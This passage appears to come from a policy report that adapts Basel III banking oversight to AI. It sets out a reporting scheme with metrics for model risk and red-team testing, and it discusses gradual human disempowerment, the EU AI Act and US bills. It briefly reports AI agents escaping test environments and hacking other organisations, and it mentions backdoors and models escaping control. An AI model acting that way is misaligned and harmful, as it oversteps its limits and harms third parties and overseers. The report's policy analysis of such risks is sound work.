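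The first of the scheme's two layers is for reporting. Developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors to a national coordinator. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and passes them to expert groups with prepared response plans. In the United States, Mehta suggests two Commerce Department bodies for the job, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither has the legal power to demand reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

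The second layer uses three metrics to decide how strictly to control a model. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage it could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts how long experts have spent trying to break the model:

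CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

An hour of testing counts for less if the tester works for the developer or can't examine the model's internals. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta gives no formula for it.

In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. The developer has disclosed too little to determine autonomy and reach precisely, so the coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This roughly doubles the ECAR and puts the model in the strictest tier. Testers have logged 1,680 hours, but only 588 count after weighting.

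| Metric | Example model | Illustrative threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier |
| CRTH | 588 hours | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not robust enough |

The developer must then isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from changing production software until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. Penalizing developers for uncertainty is a good idea because it gives them a reason to disclose more.

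A Capability Surge Index serves the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important laboratories, along with progress on tests of dangerous capabilities and of AI agents. The coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could choose not to tighten the rules.

Mehta takes six mechanisms from Basel III. The last column below is original to this report and suggests what each might look like for cumulative automation.

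| Basel III mechanism | Mehta's version for AI laboratories | Possible version for cumulative automation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital based on risk | More testing and audits for riskier models | More trained staff for functions that are harder to restore |
| Extra duties for the largest banks | Strictest standards for "systemically important AI institutions" | Extra duties for suppliers that run many essential functions |
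| Countercyclical buffers | Tighter controls when capabilities surge | Larger staff reserves as more offices automate |
| Public disclosure | Published computing use, safety results and incidents | Published results of drills and appeals |
| Living wills | Plans to retire or shut down a model | Plans to return work to people |
| Central banks' technical expertise | A government unit with machine-learning experts | Auditors who understand both the AI and the office |

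Mehta's scheme applies macroprudential oversight to AI developers but not to society as a whole. Its coordinator would look for failures that could spread between developers, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of two companies' models, and for dependence on the same data, cloud providers or tools. Nobody in the invented city would have anything to report, because its four systems work as intended and none of the scheme's categories covers people whom institutions no longer need.

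The metrics would need changes to serve this purpose. Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the industry leader, so if every model's reach grew tenfold, each model's R would stay the same. That works for ranking models, but it would hide the growth that matters for cumulative automation.

### Where the comparison fails

Mehta accepts that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor who finds a hidden debt knows that another figure is wrong too. Influence has no such rule, so a town can claim that its residents have plenty of it without any other figure having to match.

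Bank regulation relies on estimates, as any measure of influence would. Banks have used their own models to make their assets look safer, and the latest Basel rules limit this by requiring a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard calculation. Unannounced drills could provide a similar independent check on estimates of influence. They would work reasonably well for one office but wouldn't produce a national total.

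Influence also has no market price. SRISK measures banks' capital shortfalls using share prices, which fall when investors become worried. There is no such price for a town's ability to govern itself. This difference seems less serious, because the credit-to-GDP gap works without share prices.

The lack of a lender of last resort is a bigger problem. A central bank can quickly create money to lend to a sound bank that runs short, but no authority can produce experienced detectives that fast. Some countries keep reserves of people. In 2020 Britain temporarily registered thousands of doctors who had recently stopped practising. That was possible because they still had the skills. A reserve of former clerks or detectives would shrink every year as their skills faded, unless someone trained replacements.

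The deepest difference may be timing, because financial regulators build up buffers in booms and release them in busts, while the automation of offices might simply continue. Suppose total ECAR rises from 2.0 to 2.6 one quarter and to 3.0 the next. Growth slows from 30% to 15%, so the surge index falls and the coordinator may relax the rules, although the total has never been higher. The credit-to-GDP gap has the same weakness, because the trend eventually catches up with any lasting increase.

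This matters less for Mehta's purpose, which is to give safety work time to catch up during surges. For cumulative automation, a requirement should depend on the level reached, as the clerk rule does, not the speed of change. Finance has precedents for that too. Borio recommends strict permanent limits, such as limits on the size of mortgages, partly because they don't rely on officials to act at the right moment.

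Regulators also have a rough idea of what a banking crisis costs. In 2010 the Basel Committee put the typical cost at 63% of a year's GDP, spread over many years. It estimated that raising banks' capital ratio by one percentage point would lower GDP by about 0.09%. If that extra capital cut the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point, the expected benefit would be 0.63% of GDP a year, seven times the cost.

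Nobody can do this calculation for collective influence. In a case of relative disempowerment, a calculation based on GDP would count the loss of influence as a gain. Societies already hold jury trials and secret ballots without estimating their effect on GDP, and a parliament could likewise decide that people must always be able to block a clearly unlawful order. This is a reasonable way to set a minimum, but it gives little guidance on how much growth to give up for influence above that minimum.

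Mehta also considers the objection that borrowed ratios and tiers could give a false impression of rigour, and proposes treating the metrics as measuring tools that pilot exercises might prove wrong. That is fair for a pilot, but a government that adopted untested thresholds would still create that false impression.

### Could the overseer become the problem?

A body that watches the whole system would itself gain power. Mehta worries that a government could use it to spy on companies' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish laboratories that fall out of favour. Even a voluntary reporting system could later pass to a hostile government. The proposed safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the data, a board with members from laboratories and civil society, court review, and an expiry date unless legislators renew the scheme.

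These safeguards would help, but they depend on courts and legislatures that still work. An expiry date also creates the risk that a legislature under pressure from industry will let a useful scheme lapse.

Governments have a worse conflict of interest over automation than over banking, because they might benefit from needing their citizens less. Finance ministers may enjoy a boom, but they rarely benefit from a bank collapse. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people depending on state payments, and add that a state that decides what AI-made culture is acceptable would gain power over how people see the world.

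It would therefore be safer to give the overseer narrow powers. If it could decide which AI systems may operate, it could favour its allies, and every organisation that uses AI would depend on its approval. If it could only require institutions to keep trained staff and working appeals processes, its orders would leave more people able to say no, including to the overseer. A hostile government could still fill the staff posts with loyalists. The independent statistics office suggested earlier could do the measuring, and parliament could decide how to respond to the results. This would be slower than the direct authority that Garicano and Lastra wanted, but speed matters less for disempowerment that takes years than for a bank run.

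### What existing and proposed laws would allow

Kulveit and colleagues propose four groups of interventions: measuring the loss of human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and researching how to keep a civilisation of people and AI systems aligned with human interests. Their suggested limits on AI include mandatory human oversight, restrictions on AI owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue that would pay for people to keep taking part in key sectors. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can understand without AI, and AI delegates that advocate for their users' interests.

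They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each limit gives up some of AI's benefits, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may end up in the places where people have the least influence. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can investigate suspected failures and fine companies up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In early December it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers these incidents.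 The case, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test of the rules, concerns specific events at individual companies.

The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a model from the market, but only if the risk comes from that provider's model. Two other parts of the Act come closer to what cumulative automation would require. The Commission can add uses to existing areas of the high-risk list, and must consider factors such as how widely a use has spread and how easily people can reverse its results. Once the high-risk rules apply, national authorities will also be able to act against a system that follows every rule but still threatens fundamental rights or other public interests.

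An authority could use a finding about total automation as evidence under either provision, but the remedy would still apply to individual systems. Adding a use to the list requires each maker to run its own risk-management process, and an order against the city's police system would not change the systems at the tax office, the bank or the newspaper.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before the US Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

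- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises, scaled duties to the size of the developer.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

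The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a system-wide tool. It would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Limits on every leading developer at once could slow automation everywhere, much as a countercyclical buffer might slow lending. But the limits mainly target AI that improves itself without people, and they wouldn't restrict how many offices adopt existing models. Most of the bill also wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

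The proposed legislation's emergency power, which would start almost immediately, is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A gradual loss of influence would rarely look immediate enough to qualify.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would exclude cumulative effects even more clearly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026)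 considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| Intervention | EU AI Act | Main provisions of the three US bills |
|---|---|---|
| Measure people's collective influence | No | No |
| Require human oversight | Yes, for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Possible under the SAFE AI Act, for advanced AI developers |
| Restrict AI ownership of assets | No | No |
| Tax AI revenue to support human participation | No | No |
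| Slow AI development across companies | No | Possible under the SAFE AI Act |
| Act on a finding about total automation | Only as evidence about particular uses or systems | Not clearly |

Governments can do some of this through ordinary law. In 2024, for example, US railway regulators required most trains to have at least two crew members. They justified the rule on safety grounds, but it also meant that railways continued to need those workers. A parliament could require tax offices to keep trained clerks without first proving that any AI system is dangerous. But it would have to persuade taxpayers to pay for clerks who seem unnecessary, and no public body appears to be responsible for working out how many clerks a country needs.
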